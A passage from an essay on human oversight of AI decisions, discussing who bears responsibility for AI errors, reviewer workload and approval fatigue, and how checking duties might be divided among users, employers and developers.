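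Step 3 is harder to test, because it concerns what governments would have done without the promise of oversight. They might have bought a safer system, bought none, or bought the same system and let it run unsupervised.

Defenders of personal responsibility reply that somebody has to answer for a decision. A court cannot fine a language model or take away its licence, and a patient or student who wants a decision changed needs a person with the authority to change it. Responsibility can also improve behaviour. When Kelley and colleagues asked about checking in their survey, one person wrote "Always as I am responsible for the results".

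This reply shows why someone must be responsible, but not who it should be. Suppose an employer gives a reviewer 200 AI decisions to approve in an eight-hour day, and comparing each one with its evidence takes 15 minutes. Checking them all properly would take 50 hours, so the reviewer has time to check only 32. Punishing the reviewer when a wrong decision gets through would not provide the other 42 hours. The manager who set the quota is just as capable of answering for the result, and could have prevented it.

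Green's objection and the reply are therefore compatible. It is fair to hold reviewers accountable when they had the time, evidence and authority to stop an error. Otherwise, whoever decided to use the system under those conditions is responsible. The Delaware judge made a similar distinction when he spared a lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, though that lawyer's readiness to accept blame may also have counted.

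### Duties on users and duties on developers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight should be a joint effort, but in practice nearly all of the burden falls on users. AI companies tell people to review results and double-check important facts, but provide few of the tools needed to do so. An agent may take hundreds of steps, faster than anyone can follow, and then ask its user to approve the next one.

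Users, the organisations that employ them and the developers of AI systems can each do something that the others cannot:

| | What they control | What they often cannot control or know |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to check an output and whether to act on it | The system's error rate, or the time available |
| Employer or agency | The uses it allows, the number of outputs per reviewer, and audits | How the model works |
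| Developer | The error rate, and how easily people can trace claims to evidence | The facts and stakes of each use |

Developers can often spare users a check with far less effort than users would spend doing it themselves. If a million people each spend two minutes finding out whether a reference exists, they spend more than 33,000 hours in total. A developer could have the software search for every reference before it displays an answer.

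Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important moments and displays that help users understand what an agent has done. They want employers to rotate staff and train them to recognise fatigue and keep up their own skills. They base these proposals on earlier research and did not test them, and extra pauses could add to approval fatigue if they appear too often. They also warn that developers may train later models on users' responses, in which case an approval from someone who did not look would teach the model that its error was acceptable.

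Duties on developers cannot replace a check by someone who knows the purpose of the work. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot does not know that an analyst's client will set a price from a particular revenue figure, or which financial year the client means. If developers were liable for every such mistake, they might withdraw useful features or attach warnings to everything, and people in the survey already disliked vague warnings.

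The case for developer liability is strongest where a company controls both the system and its use. In Utah's acne pilot, for example, the company runs the AI that prescribes, and the state bars it from disclaiming liability for medical harm. Patients have no practical way to check the prescription, so giving them a duty to do so would protect nobody. Lawyers who use a general chatbot, by contrast, know that a court will rely on the citations, and they can look them up before they sign.
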